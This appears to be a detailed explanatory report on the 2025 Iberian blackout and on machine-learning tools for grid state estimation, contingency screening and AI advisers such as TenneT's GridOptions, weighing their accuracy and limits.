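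*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body, found that fewer large voltage-controlling generators were in service at the time than at any other time recorded in 2025. Iberdrola and Endesa, two utilities that own power stations in Spain, paid for the analysis, so there is reason for caution about its criticism of the grid operator, but others can easily check the generator count.

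The voltage began to swing noticeably at 10:30. Solar output was growing, prices were falling and Spain was exporting up to 5 gigawatts, Modern Power Systems reported. When the price went below zero, some wind and solar plants cut their output quickly, then raised it again when the price recovered. Each change altered how much reactive power the plants absorbed, which moved the voltage. Spain had also shortened its intraday trading intervals from an hour to 15 minutes the month before. At one point that morning, the voltage moved by about 45 kilovolts in five minutes, and relays disconnected some large customers.

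A second problem was oscillation. All the generators in an alternating-current grid turn in step, and the lines between them act somewhat like springs. A disturbance can set groups of generators swinging against each other, sending power back and forth along the lines. A local oscillation of 0.63 cycles a second began at 12:03, and a slower one, at 0.21 cycles a second, spread through the continental grid between 12:19 and 12:22.

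The most important property of such an oscillation is how quickly it dies away, which engineers express as a damping ratio. Good practice is to keep the ratio above 5 per cent, at which a swing halves in about two cycles. EPRI estimated that the ratio in Spain was 1 per cent or less during the oscillations. At 1 per cent, a swing takes 11 cycles to halve, which is more than 50 seconds for the slower oscillation.

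### The cure for one problem fed the other

The Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure for oscillations. They switched lines back into service, which ties generators together more firmly. They also cut the flow from Spain to France and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a constant amount of power. The oscillations died down.

The operators' actions raised the voltage. Each reconnected line supplied reactive power. With lower exports, lines carried less current and absorbed less reactive power. To reduce the exports, operators turned down wind and solar plants, which then absorbed less as well. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors when the voltage was low during the oscillations, and by 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was in service. The panel judged that the voltage was still within its operational range at that point.

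Spain's lines carried power, damped oscillations and helped set the voltage, which makes them an example of Perrow's components with several functions. Operators had been keeping some of them out of service to hold the voltage down, so reconnecting them under the oscillation procedure removed a precaution against overvoltage. Each step was reasonable on its own, and most of the physics was familiar. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) concludes that operators elsewhere should recheck established procedures for side effects as their grids change.

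### Twenty-four seconds

Small wind and solar units, many of them on rooftops, began to disconnect at about 12:32. Their owners and neighbours then drew more power from the main grid. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) put the increase at about 317 megawatts. Larger plants began to disconnect next.

| Time | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada tripped, cutting off 355 MW of wind and solar power | The grid side of the transformer was at 417.9 kV |
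| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar power in Badajoz disconnected | The last voltage reading there was 434 kV |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar power in five provinces disconnected | The voltage was still climbing |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe | Frequency was dropping |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected | 24 seconds had passed since the Granada trip |
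| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stopped exporting to France | Spain and Portugal were now isolated |

The first trip is puzzling because 417.9 kilovolts is below even Portugal's limit. The relay that acted was protecting a network behind the transformer, where the voltage was different. A transformer can adjust its ratio to steady that voltage, but the automatic mechanism typically waits 10 to 60 seconds before its first adjustment. EPRI thought the grid voltage had most likely risen faster than the transformer could respond, which left the voltage behind it too high.

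From then on, rising voltage tripped plants, and losing those plants raised the voltage further. The plants had been absorbing reactive power, and if all 2,010 megawatts in the three trips had been at the strongest setting, the grid lost about 400 megavars of absorption. Losing the south-western plants also left some lines carrying less power and absorbing less reactive power, which added to the rise. The loss of generation also lowered the frequency, which triggered automatic load shedding, the last defence against a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers could have stopped the Ohio cascade, but in Spain it removed demand that was helping to hold the voltage down. The panel concluded that load shedding could not stop a blackout of this type, and EPRI thought it might have made the overvoltage worse.

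The Spanish government (2025) timed the complete loss of voltage at 12:33:30.

### How a grid can pass a test of single losses and still collapse

After the blackout, two trade publications reported that the grid had met the N-1 rule that morning. Power Peak Digest attributed this to Europe's regional coordination centres, which check neighbouring grid operators' plans against each other and had found no N-1 violations during planning. Digital Substation made the stronger claim that the system was N-1 secure by all the operators' calculations through that morning. The narrower claim about planning is better supported. A planning check applies to the grid that engineers expect to have, and between that forecast and 12:32 the operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected the voltage. EPRI found no information in the investigators' reports up to October 2025 about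 which real-time tools Spain's control room had or what those tools showed.

Even a successful real-time check could have missed a plant disconnecting. In a hypothetical case, a program tests the loss of the Granada transformer by removing 355 megawatts from its model and recalculating the voltages. It finds 425 kilovolts in Badajoz and reports no violation, because Spain's limit is 435. That result is correct only if every plant in Badajoz stays connected at 425 kilovolts. If a plant's relay is set lower than the rules allow, or measures the voltage at a different point in the plant's network, the plant can disconnect and make the calculated voltages wrong.

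Contingency analysis also typically runs only every five, ten or 15 minutes. In one ten-minute period on 28 April, the operators disconnected 17 shunt reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of the direct-current link. An analysis that finished at the start of that period would have been out of date by the end, and the grid might have become insecure without any display changing.

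EPRI also pointed out that such tools normally simulate only physical faults, such as a short circuit or the loss of a line. The disturbances that morning included plants responding to a price and operators following a procedure. Nobody would list these as contingencies, because they are not failures. Testing more simultaneous failures would not be enough either, because the later trips resulted from the first and from the rising voltage, and a program could find them only by modelling the relays.

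Red Eléctrica (2025) argued in its own report that a series of cumulative circumstances had "far exceeded" the N-1 criterion. This is true of the event as a whole, but the first large loss was a single transformer carrying 355 megawatts, far less than a large nuclear reactor produces. The peninsula had separated from its neighbours 24 seconds later. A grid that cannot survive that loss lacks the security N-1 is meant to ensure, even if its calculations show otherwise. UKERC judged that the conditions were challenging but "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable".

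### What the control room could not see, and what was already known

Some of the missing information was not available to any operator. Solar installations smaller than 1 megawatt had no real-time monitoring, according to Digital Substation, so the local network companies could not see their output or predict when they would switch off. The high-voltage grid's operators had no reliable list of the settings on plants' relays. The panel found that many of these settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. At least ten of the trips broke the applicable rules. Sensors that could record the oscillations precisely were on important lines and not at power stations, so it was hard to tell where the oscillations came from, even afterwards.

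On 22 April, six days before the blackout, the voltage in south-west Spain rose by about 20 kilovolts in under two minutes. It passed 440 kilovolts in places, and relays disconnected some companies' equipment. At that rate, the voltage would cross a 5-kilovolt margin in less than 30 seconds. Two days later, the voltage in the same region fell just as fast. EPRI could not establish from the published reports whether Red Eléctrica had treated either event as a serious risk.

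The rule that kept wind and solar plants from controlling voltage was also a known weakness. EPRI found that almost all grids with a large share of renewables had given up the practice ten to twenty years earlier. According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had identified the problem and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. Strategic Energy reported that Spain updated the rule on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout.

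In calls with the local network company in the south-west on the day of the blackout, the operators discussed a shortage of generators able to control voltage in the south and treated it as one cause of their difficulties. Endesa supplied recordings of the calls to EPRI. The operators also cited the market's merit order, the rule of running the cheapest plants first, as an obstacle to getting more of these generators. Nobody in the recordings discusses whether they could override it. The operators perceived the problem and understood a good part of it, but they did not change which plants were running.

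Responsibility remains in dispute. Carbon Brief reported that the Spanish government's inquiry blamed errors at conventional power stations and "bad planning" by the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. The ENTSO-E panel found that some conventional stations did not absorb the reactive power that Spain's rules required. But those rules counted a station as compliant if it met its target for 75 per cent of each hour, and set no financial penalty for falling short. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reported that Red Eléctrica denied wrongdoing.

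### What a better tool could have shown before 12:32

The two hours from 10:30 were long enough for software to help. Voltage was reacting unusually strongly to small changes in output. A display could have shown how many kilovolts it moved for each 100 megawatts, and how much reactive power generators and reactors could still absorb. If the first number rose while the second fell, it would have meant that the grid was losing its ability to correct itself, even with every voltage inside its limit. EPRI noted that Spain's rules limited voltage but did not define a margin of this kind. A running estimate of the damping ratio would have shown whether reconnecting each line helped to damp the grid's oscillations.

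Simulating the oscillation procedure before the operators used it would probably have been the most valuable calculation. A standard grid model can calculate how the voltage changes when five lines return to service and exports fall. The simulation would likely have shown a need to connect reactors at the same time or start additional power stations. Gas plants would have taken too long to start, but hydroelectric plants start quickly, can control voltage and, with the right controls, can also damp oscillations. Many hydroelectric plants had shut down that morning as prices fell. EPRI found no explanation in the public reports for why the operators did not call them back.

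Software could not have predicted the cascade itself from the information Red Eléctrica had. A learned model fitted to the operator's own simulations would have relied on the same assumption that plants obeyed the rules on relay settings, so its results would also have shown a secure grid, only faster. Brazil had a similar problem in 2023. Its operators' models misrepresented wind and solar plants, so the operators were unaware of the risk they were running, and the loss of one line led to a blackout for about 30 million people. Fixing such problems starts with collecting settings and testing plants.

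To help, a better warning would also have had to change what operators did. The security assessment that morning had supported running without the extra unit, and a second program with the same result would only have made that decision look sounder. A different result would have given operators grounds to depart from the merit order, if they knew they had the authority to do so.

After 12:32:57, no advisory tool could have helped a human operator. The second large trip came 19 seconds after the first, and the separation from France and Morocco came five seconds after that. In 19 seconds, an operator would have had to notice the Granada trip, read a recommendation, believe it, choose a reactor and switch it in. Even at 12:32, when the voltage was climbing more slowly, the operators did not have enough time to connect the remaining reactors by hand.

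Only automatic equipment acts fast enough, and other grids use it. RTE, the French operator, has automatic switching on about half of its reactors and capacitors. In Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched in quick succession after a fault that lasted seven seconds, and helped to prevent a collapse. Wind and solar plants that control voltage also respond automatically. But the relays that disconnected the Spanish plants were automatic too, and each protected only a single piece of equipment. Engineers need to know the relays' settings to design further automatic control that works alongside them.

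### The panel's recommendations and North Macedonia

The panel's recommendations include better detection, modelling and damping of oscillations, and closer exchange of data between grid operators, local networks and power plants. Digital Substation's account also lists a real-time display of reactive power margins that alerts operators before the voltage becomes critical, more of the precise sensors that were too sparse in Spain, and automatic detection of oscillations. Other proposals would make the calculations more accurate by changing the grid. Generators would control voltage, protection settings would match the rules, small units would have to stay connected through brief voltage rises, and the whole continent would keep its 400-kilovolt grids between 380 and 420 kilovolts. The panel considered all of this already technically feasible.

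The lower limit bears on whether operators keep any gain from better monitoring as safety margin. On 22 April the voltage in south-west Spain rose so quickly that even a 20-kilovolt margin would have lasted less than two minutes. This weakens the argument a company might make that better monitoring would let it keep running safely at 435 kilovolts because it would see trouble coming.

In May 2025, a month after the Iberian blackout, North Macedonia also lost power. According to EPRI, the voltage rose during the night until overvoltage protection disconnected transformers on the grid. A separate ENTSO-E panel confirmed overvoltage as the cause in its final report, which Balkan Green Energy News covered in April 2026. Solar plants generate nothing at night, so this case is further evidence that overvoltage can bring down a grid without a surge of solar power.

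## Machine-learned state estimation and contingency screening

On the day of the Iberian blackout, the grid was changing faster than a typical security analysis could follow. Conventional software is also too slow to test many combinations of failures in the time available. Researchers are training machine-learning models to imitate the two slow calculations involved, state estimation and contingency analysis.

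### How an estimator weighs its meters

State estimation starts from a model of measurement:

z = h(x) + e

Here z is the list of readings, h(x) is the list that perfect sensors would give if the grid were in state x, and e is the list of sensor errors. The state consists of the size and phase angle of the voltage at every point where lines meet. The phase angle is how far ahead or behind the voltage is in its cycle, and power flows from points that are ahead to points that are behind. Weighted least squares, the standard method, chooses the state that minimises J, the weighted sum of squares given earlier.

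Suppose two meters on one line read 100 and 104 megawatts, with standard errors of 2 and 4. Each reading has a weight of 1/σ², so the weights are 0.25 and 0.0625, and the more accurate meter counts four times as much:

x = (0.25 × 100 + 0.0625 × 104) / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 100.8 MW

This estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 megawatts, smaller than either meter's. The gaps between the readings and the estimate, called residuals, are −0.8 and 3.2 megawatts. Dividing each by its meter's standard error and squaring gives 0.16 and 0.64, which add up to a J of 0.80.

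The residual test compares J with a value that ordinary sensor noise would rarely exceed. With two readings and one unknown, noise alone pushes J above 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so a J of 0.80 passes. If the less accurate meter had read 112, J would have been 7.2 and the test would have failed. That would have shown a fault somewhere, but a third reading would be needed to locate it.

The test measures only whether the readings agree with each other and with the map of the network. If both meters overstated the flow by 15 megawatts, J would still be 0.80, so an attacker could exploit the test by falsifying both readings by the same amount. The test can also miss an error in the map. Suppose two identical lines run side by side, carrying 200 megawatts in total, and one trips while the map still shows both in service. If each line has its own meter, readings of 200 and 0 contradict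 the map and J becomes very large. If a single meter measures the total, its reading still fits the map, and the estimator reports 100 megawatts on each line while the remaining line carries 200.

A real grid has thousands of unknowns, and power depends on products of voltages and sines of angles, so no single formula gives the answer. The program starts from a guess, approximates the equations near it as linear, solves them to get a new guess, and repeats until the changes are negligible, though sometimes the guesses never converge.

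### What a learned estimator replaces

A learned estimator uses a neural network to estimate the grid's state from sensor readings in one pass, without the repeated solving. To train it, engineers use a conventional program to generate thousands of grid states, calculate what the sensors would read in each, add noise, and adjust the network until it recovers the states from the readings. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) calls state estimation an inverse problem because it works back from incomplete, noisy and sometimes corrupted readings to the voltages that produced them.

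A learned estimator can also fill gaps in the readings. Weighted least squares needs at least as many independent readings as unknowns. If a communications fault removes too many readings, several states fit the rest equally well, and the method cannot determine which is correct. A learned estimator gives a state that resembles its training examples. For instance, if one substation's demand has always been about half of its neighbour's, the estimator will fill in 50 megawatts when the neighbour's reading is 100. This estimate will be close on almost every day, but not if a fault has cut off half the substation's customers.

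*Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) presents an estimator for grids with too few phasor measurement units, the fast and precisely timed sensors that were sparse in Spain. The estimator outperformed conventional optimisation and earlier learned models on several test grids, including when lines were switched, sensors failed or readings were bad. The paper also derives an upper limit on the estimator's error for a given change in the network. If that limit is tight enough, it could help engineers decide when to stop relying on the estimator.

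*GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at IBM, Hydro-Québec and several universities, makes a bigger claim. It reports that its model handles noisy readings and wrong grid data better than weighted least squares, the conventional method, and always gives a high-quality estimate, even when that method finds no solution.

A learned estimate would help a control room that otherwise had none, but it could also hide the warning that a failed estimate gives. In the 2003 blackout, the regional coordinator MISO learned that its grid model was wrong because its estimator's error was too large to accept, and an analyst looked for the cause. He might have had no reason to look if the screen had shown a plausible estimate. Engineers can keep most of the warning by using the measurement function h to calculate what the meters should read under the learned estimate, then applying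 the residual test to the differences from the actual readings. This check takes very little computing, and a learned estimator is harder to defend without it.

### Following the wires

Most recent models for this work are graph neural networks, which represent the grid as points, called buses, joined by lines and transformers. *PhyPro-FM* (Yang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for contingency analysis. Each bus starts with a list of numbers for its demand, generation and equipment, and each line has a list for its electrical properties. In each round of message passing, the model updates each line's numbers from those of the buses at its ends, then updates each bus's numbers from the lines that meet there. After six rounds, each bus's numbers reflect conditions up to six lines away.

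The same rule applies at every bus, so engineers can represent the loss of a line by deleting it from the graph, without designing a new network. Researchers therefore hope these models will work on layouts they have not seen. The models have more difficulty with effects that cross the whole grid at once, such as when a change in one generator's output shifts phase angles hundreds of kilometres away. Puech and colleagues note that adding rounds slows the calculation and can blur the differences between buses. Yang and colleagues instead give every bus a shared summary of the whole grid.

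Physics-informed training changes what counts as an error. An ordinary network learns to match the correct voltages and angles, but tiny errors in angle can produce large errors in power. The flow on a line is roughly

P = 100 × (θ₁ − θ₂) / X megawatts

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles at its ends in radians and X is its reactance (its opposition to alternating current) in the industry's usual units. With X at 0.01, an angle error of a thousandth of a radian changes the flow by 10 megawatts. Some real connections have an X a hundred times smaller, and there the same error changes the flow by 1,000 megawatts.

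Yang and colleagues therefore add penalties for errors in line flows and in the angle difference across each line. After the network finishes, they recalculate the flow on very low-reactance connections using the rule that the power entering a bus must equal the power leaving it. They trained the model on five public test grids with 39 to 3,012 buses, randomly varying demand, generation and line properties, and tested it on single and double outages that were not in the training data.

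On the largest grid, the average error in line flow was 0.0026 units, or about 0.26 megawatts if each unit is the customary 100 megawatts. The worst line in each case was off by about 6 megawatts on average. Without the flow penalties, the average error was about 1.5 megawatts and the worst-line error was about 48. Errors were almost the same for double outages as for single ones, but on the 39-bus grid they nearly doubled, probably because losing two lines disturbs a small grid more.

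These are good results for unfamiliar outages, with some reservations. The rival models did much worse, but Yang and colleagues retrained them without the flow penalties, so the test is weak evidence of how well those models perform at their best. The paper gives no run times, although speed is the main reason to use such a model. The model also relies on past snapshots of the grid as a guide, which the paper describes as coming from systems with an identical layout. If the layout has to match exactly, a grid will have no snapshots for two lines that have never been out together, and engineers will have to calculate some.

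Yang and colleagues justify the emphasis on flows by arguing that overloaded lines lead directly to blackouts, while small voltage deviations within the permitted range usually have no immediate severe consequences. The Iberian blackout, caused by excessive voltage, is a reason to question that ranking. Their model still predicts voltage accurately. Its average error on the largest grid would be less than 0.1 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt line, far smaller than the 5-kilovolt margin in Spain.

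### One model for many grids

A model fitted to one grid has to be fitted again for the next. Developers of grid foundation models try to avoid this by training one large model on many grids, so that a utility can apply it to its own network with little or no further training. Most of these models are built for two standard problems, power flow and optimal power flow. Solving power flow means calculating voltages and line flows from known demand and generation, and contingency analysis repeats this calculation for each possible loss of equipment. Solving optimal power flow means finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without breaking any operating limit.

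GENCO handles power flow, optimal power flow and state estimation on grids of up to 10,000 buses. Puech and colleagues claim it is up to 30 times faster than the standard full calculation for power flow and up to 81 times faster for optimal power flow. *GridSFM* (2026) describes a model with 15 million parameters, trained on 54 network layouts of 500 to 4,000 buses. It can give a conventional solver a starting guess, known as a warm start. Its developers report that this cut the number of iterations by a factor of up to 7.6 on a 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid. The conventional solver still produces the final answer, so a bad guess slows the calculation but doesn't make the result less accurate.

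All of these figures are the developers' own best cases. Puech and colleagues themselves criticise the field for often comparing the speed of a neural network on many parallel processors with that of a conventional program on a single processor core. Reported speed gains also depend on whether the timing includes preparing and moving the data.

The DC approximation, an older method, is also faster than the full calculation. It treats every voltage as normal and ignores reactive power, which makes power flow a simple linear problem. GENCO takes about twice as long, so the learned model has no speed advantage for a rough check of line loadings, but it also calculates voltages and reactive power. A screen that used only the DC approximation would have missed the rising voltage in Spain.

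Optimal power flow leaves less room for error. The cheapest arrangement usually runs at least one line or generator at its limit, because otherwise the operator could save more money. A small error in a learned solution can therefore push equipment past its limit.

### Screening 50 million pairs

A grid with n elements has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of losses and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible triples. At a thousandth of a second per case on one processor, the 50 million pairs in a grid of 10,000 elements take almost 14 hours, and the 167 billion triples would take more than five years. A model 30 times faster would cut these times to about 28 minutes and 64 days.

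Engineers can use the fast model to screen for suspicious cases, then run the full calculation on those. If 1,000 of the 50 million pairs are dangerous, and the screen catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it sends 990 dangerous pairs and about 500,000 harmless ones to the full calculation, which takes a little over eight minutes. That calculation rules out the harmless pairs, so false alarms only add computing time. The other ten dangerous pairs never reach the full calculation, and the operator's display gives no sign of them.

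The 99 per cent figure does not show which ten dangerous pairs the screen missed. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 dangerous pairs are familiar and 50 involve an unusual state of the grid. The screen could miss one familiar pair and nine unusual ones and still score 99 per cent overall, while missing nearly a fifth of the cases that operators are least likely to work out for themselves.

Engineers can reduce misses by lowering the threshold for flagging a pair. If flagging 5 per cent of harmless pairs reduced the misses to one, the full calculation would take about 42 minutes to check the resulting 2.5 million pairs. Engineers can also audit the screen by recalculating a random selection of the pairs it passed. This can expose a broken screen, but is unlikely to find the few misses of one that is working normally. Checking 500,000 pairs would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding any of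 ten misses, but would almost certainly find at least one of 500.

For one snapshot of one grid, running the full calculations may be better than using a learned screen. The calculations are independent of each other, so 100 processors could check every pair of failures in about eight minutes and miss nothing that the grid model contains. The case for learned models is stronger when engineers want to test the pairs against many forecasts of wind, sunshine and demand, because 100 forecasts mean 5 billion cases. Neither approach makes it practical to test every triple while the grid is running.

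### Beyond the training data

The most direct evidence on unusual states comes from *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (2026), an outside test of GENCO, GridSFM and a third released model, LUMINA, by Jolotia and Pareek of the Indian Institute of Technology Roorkee. They changed the layout of grids the models had trained on, raised demand beyond the training range and tried grids absent from the training data. They measured errors against a full calculation and used the DC approximation as the baseline a useful model should beat.

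| Model | Near its training conditions | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| GENCO, after extra training on a 118-bus grid | Error in angle 7.6 times smaller than DC | More than twice the DC error when 12 lines became ten times longer |
| LUMINA, 2,000-bus grid | Error in generator settings 2.5 times smaller than DC at normal demand | 16 times the DC error at the grid's loading limit |
| LUMINA, unseen grid | Error in generator settings 5 times smaller than DC on a training grid | 17 times the DC error on a new grid with similar properties |
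| GridSFM, unseen grids | Error in generator settings close to its training value on fairly similar grids | 10 times the DC error on the least similar grid |

After extra training, however, GENCO still beat the DC approximation whenever the researchers removed or added lines, although its error rose by up to 5.5 times after removals and up to 20 times after additions. On the 2,000-bus grid, GridSFM stayed more accurate than DC up to the loading limit, which was 31 per cent above normal demand. GridSFM had trained on demand up to 20 per cent above normal, and LUMINA only up to 1 per cent. Jolotia and Pareek attribute GridSFM's slower decline in accuracy to its wider training range.

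Removing a line caused less trouble than adding one, and Jolotia and Pareek offer a mathematical reason. In the DC approximation, a matrix B describes how strongly the buses are connected. Adding a line of strength b gives B + b·aaᵀ, where the vector a marks the line's two ends, and removing a line subtracts a similar term. Every grid with lines removed is therefore more weakly connected than the original, and so is every average of such grids. A grid with a new line lies outside the range of the training examples, so the model must extrapolate. Jolotia and Pareek caution that this reasoning is only indicative for the full calculation.

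This matters in daily operation as well as when a company builds a line. Spanish operators returned lines to service shortly before the blackout. Their return would count as an addition for a model trained only on a network with those lines open. Training on the network with every existing line in service would avoid the problem.

Heavy demand causes a different problem. As demand rises, voltage falls slowly at first, then steeply, until demand reaches a maximum beyond which the equations have no solution and a real grid would collapse. Models trained on normal demand learn the gentle part of the curve. Beyond its training range, GENCO's predicted voltage fell much more slowly than the true voltage, so an operator relying on it would have thought the grid was in better condition than it was. At that maximum, its errors were a hundred to a thousand times larger than in normal conditions.

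Parts of the test were arguably extreme. On the 118-bus grid, the limit was about two and a half to three and a half times normal demand, which no operator would plan for, and few real lines are wrong in the records by a factor of ten. But the limit was much closer to normal demand on the 2,000-bus grid, and losing lines generally brings it closer still. Smaller errors in grid data also occur, such as the halved transformer impedance in the regional coordinator's model in 2011. LUMINA does not take a line's resistance or reactance as input, so its output stayed the same however much longer the researchers made the lines, and correcting such an error in the records would not improve it.

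None of the three models indicated that it was operating outside familiar conditions. When the researchers raised demand on the 2,000-bus grid 10 per cent past the limit, GridSFM still produced generator settings, although no valid answer existed. A conventional power flow calculation failed to find a solution for 40 per cent of those answers, which is a useful warning, but only if someone runs the calculation. The measure a developer reports can also hide a problem. After one new line was added, GridSFM's cost error stayed at 1.1 per cent while nearby generators exceeded their reactive power limits by more than four times their permitted range.

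A grid's resemblance to the training data is a limited guide to whether a model will work on it. Jolotia and Pareek compared grids on size, depth and three other properties, and LUMINA failed on a new grid that fell within its training range on all five. They conclude that these models need solved examples and extra training for each new grid, which reduces the saving. *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation*, from the same year, takes a compatible view, describing learned power flow's limited generalisation beyond familiar layouts as a threat to reliability in real operations.

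### What grid operators use

Published accounts from grid operators describe much more modest uses. ERCOT, which manages about 90 per cent of electricity demand in Texas, reviews the technology in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). It had machine-learning tools that forecast how much energy the state's batteries held and how much power large flexible customers would use. It was also developing a tool to find errors in market prices. Some of these errors had gone undetected for more than six months under the existing rules.

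ERCOT lists faster security analysis only as a possible use of machine learning. It reports that its optimal power flow calculation with security limits takes so long that it has to restrict the studies it runs in real time, and that machine learning might allow more. This is good evidence that speed is a constraint in a working control room. Another possible use it lists is finding the source of oscillations, which the Spanish operators could not do. ERCOT blames slow adoption partly on the difficulty of explaining the models' results, and notes that much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access.

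*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes several projects dropped by PJM, which coordinates the electric grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. A model for forecasting power exchanges with neighbouring grids performed very well in tests, but PJM had no dedicated staff to maintain it. Another tool displayed unusual patterns of demand as a storm crossed the region, but it didn't indicate what operators should do about them, and PJM stopped the work.

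A learned model needs maintenance because it gets worse as the grid changes. Walter and colleagues cite the spring of 2020, when pandemic restrictions cut PJM's weekday peak demand by an average of 10.4 per cent and old patterns no longer held. They add that when a model's performance declines gradually, it is hard to decide when to retrain it or switch to a backup.

During a windstorm in 2022, PJM also faced the kind of emergency that pair screening is for. It had 16 transmission outages, ten contingencies to guard against and several limits at risk at once, but its tools and procedures were built mainly for one contingency threatening one limit. PJM ordered AEP to disconnect customers in advance to reduce the risk of a cascade. Researchers later developed a method that calculates the cut in demand needed to meet all the limits together and uses machine learning to suggest which local circuits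 to disconnect. The method passed its tests, but PJM staff concluded that operators would still have to verify each plan before issuing it.

### What a faster answer adds

In Ohio in 2003 and California in 2011, conventional programs were usually fast enough when they worked and someone used them. In 2011, a learned estimator could most clearly have helped the Western Area Power Administration, which lost its contingency analysis when its estimator stopped finding solutions. A model that kept supplying estimates, clearly marked as less certain, could have kept the analysis running.

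In Spain, faster calculation would have helped operators keep track of the changes they were making to the grid. But the models described here calculate steady conditions, so they do not show oscillations growing or dying away. They would also have been based on the same false assumption about relay settings.

Faster correct answers help operators understand the grid most when they are presented in a usable form. A full contingency calculation already explains a good deal, because it identifies the lost elements and the line that would overload. But a list of 990 dangerous pairs would overwhelm an operator. If 600 of those pairs overload the same transformer, software can group them and show the operator one weak point to relieve. Relieving it would also protect against some combinations that nobody tested, as relieving the Coachella Valley transformers would have done in 2011.

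The evidence suggests that errors are concentrated in conditions that the training simulations did not cover, whether or not those conditions are rare. Yang and colleagues got good results on outages absent from their model's training data, because that data contained many similar ones. Engineers can deliberately simulate heavy demand and multiple outages, as the GENCO project's data generator now does, but they cannot simulate an interaction that nobody has thought of.

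A learned screen is therefore safest as an addition to existing checks. The full calculation checks single losses in seconds, so there is little reason to use a learned model for them. If the model screens pairs of losses that nobody was checking before, operators are no worse informed when it misses one. They become worse off if the company treats an empty list as proof of safety and loads its lines more heavily, much as FirstEnergy's operators treated the absence of alarms as proof that their lines were in service.

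## GridOptions and other AI advisers in grid control rooms

Operators use state estimation and contingency analysis to see what is wrong with a grid, or what could go wrong next, but they still have to find a remedy. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) reports that operators at the time mostly explored solutions by hand and checked their choice in a simulator, with little software to suggest what to try. An AI adviser suggests remedies, which can save operators time but also lets them accept a good suggestion without understanding what it will do to the rest of the grid.

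TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, was among the first grid operators to put an AI adviser into a control room. Its tool, GridOptions, deals with congestion, which occurs when a grid cannot carry all the power that generators and customers want to send through it without overloading a line or transformer. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which covered nine substations in part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. Land there is relatively cheap, so developers want to build solar parks, but the grid has little spare capacity for their output.

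### Relieving a line by splitting a substation

Grid operators usually relieve congestion by paying some power stations to produce less and others to produce more. GridOptions looks for cheaper remedies, such as opening a switch called a busbar coupler. Lines entering a substation connect to heavy conductors called busbars, and the coupler joins two busbars so that they act as one. Opening it splits the substation in two and sends the power along different routes.

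Suppose solar parks feed 150 megawatts into each of two joined busbars, and two lines carry the 300 megawatts to the same city. If the first line has half the reactance of the second, it carries 200 megawatts and the second carries 100. If the first line's limit is 180 megawatts, it is overloaded. Opening the coupler that joins the busbars, with one line connected to each, puts 150 megawatts on each line, which is within the first line's limit.

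The equipment is unchanged, but losing either line would now cut off 150 megawatts of solar power. GridOptions therefore accepts a split only if each busbar keeps at least two connections, and it discards any arrangement in which a single loss would isolate part of the grid. It also allows at most three open couplers.

### How GridOptions finds its plans

If each of the nine substations had one coupler and only one way of splitting, there would be 130 arrangements with three or fewer couplers open. Choosing one for each hour of a day would give about 5 × 10⁵⁰ possible schedules, of which an operator working by hand can try only a few.

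The program starts from TenneT's grid model and its forecasts of demand and generation, which staff already use in the evening to check the next day's security. To save time, it uses the DC approximation to calculate the line loadings for every permitted arrangement in every hour, both with all equipment in service and after the loss of any single piece. It then keeps arrangements whose loadings stay within limits for many consecutive hours, while leaving several to choose from in every hour.

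The next step resembles route planning. Each point on the map is one arrangement at one hour, and each move to the next hour has a penalty that depends on line loadings, open couplers and the amount of switching. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route through the day with the lowest total penalty. Because some operators may care more about low loadings and others about little switching, the program repeats the search with many random sets of weights. It then groups similar plans and picks the best few from each group, usually 20 to 30 in total. Finally, TenneT's regular simulation software recalculates those plans with the full power flow equations.

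The AI in GridOptions is a search method, and none of these steps uses a learned model. The developers suggest using machine learning to speed them up.

### What operators see and decide

Operators see a table of plans that shows, for each hour, the highest line loading, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers, with high loadings in yellow and red. The default plan keeps every coupler closed, which operators prefer when it is feasible. They can open any plan to see the loadings after each possible loss, or a drawing of the switches to change. They choose a plan, or none, and arrange any switching themselves. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) classes this as AI-assisted full human control.

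On one day the developers describe, the default plan overloaded the grid in many hours, and switching two substations in the morning removed all but one of the overloads. They report that simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. That figure comes from an early version, has no published analysis of a large set of days behind it, and rests on forecasts that they acknowledge are usually flawed. They propose checking the plans afterwards against real-time measurements.

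The first deployment tested a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast. The developers did not give operators a new set each day because the calculation took too long and the new plans could overload them. Operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. Staff would revise the list about once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. This gave the operators a chance to learn a small number of plans well, but on an unusual day the best plan might not be on the list.

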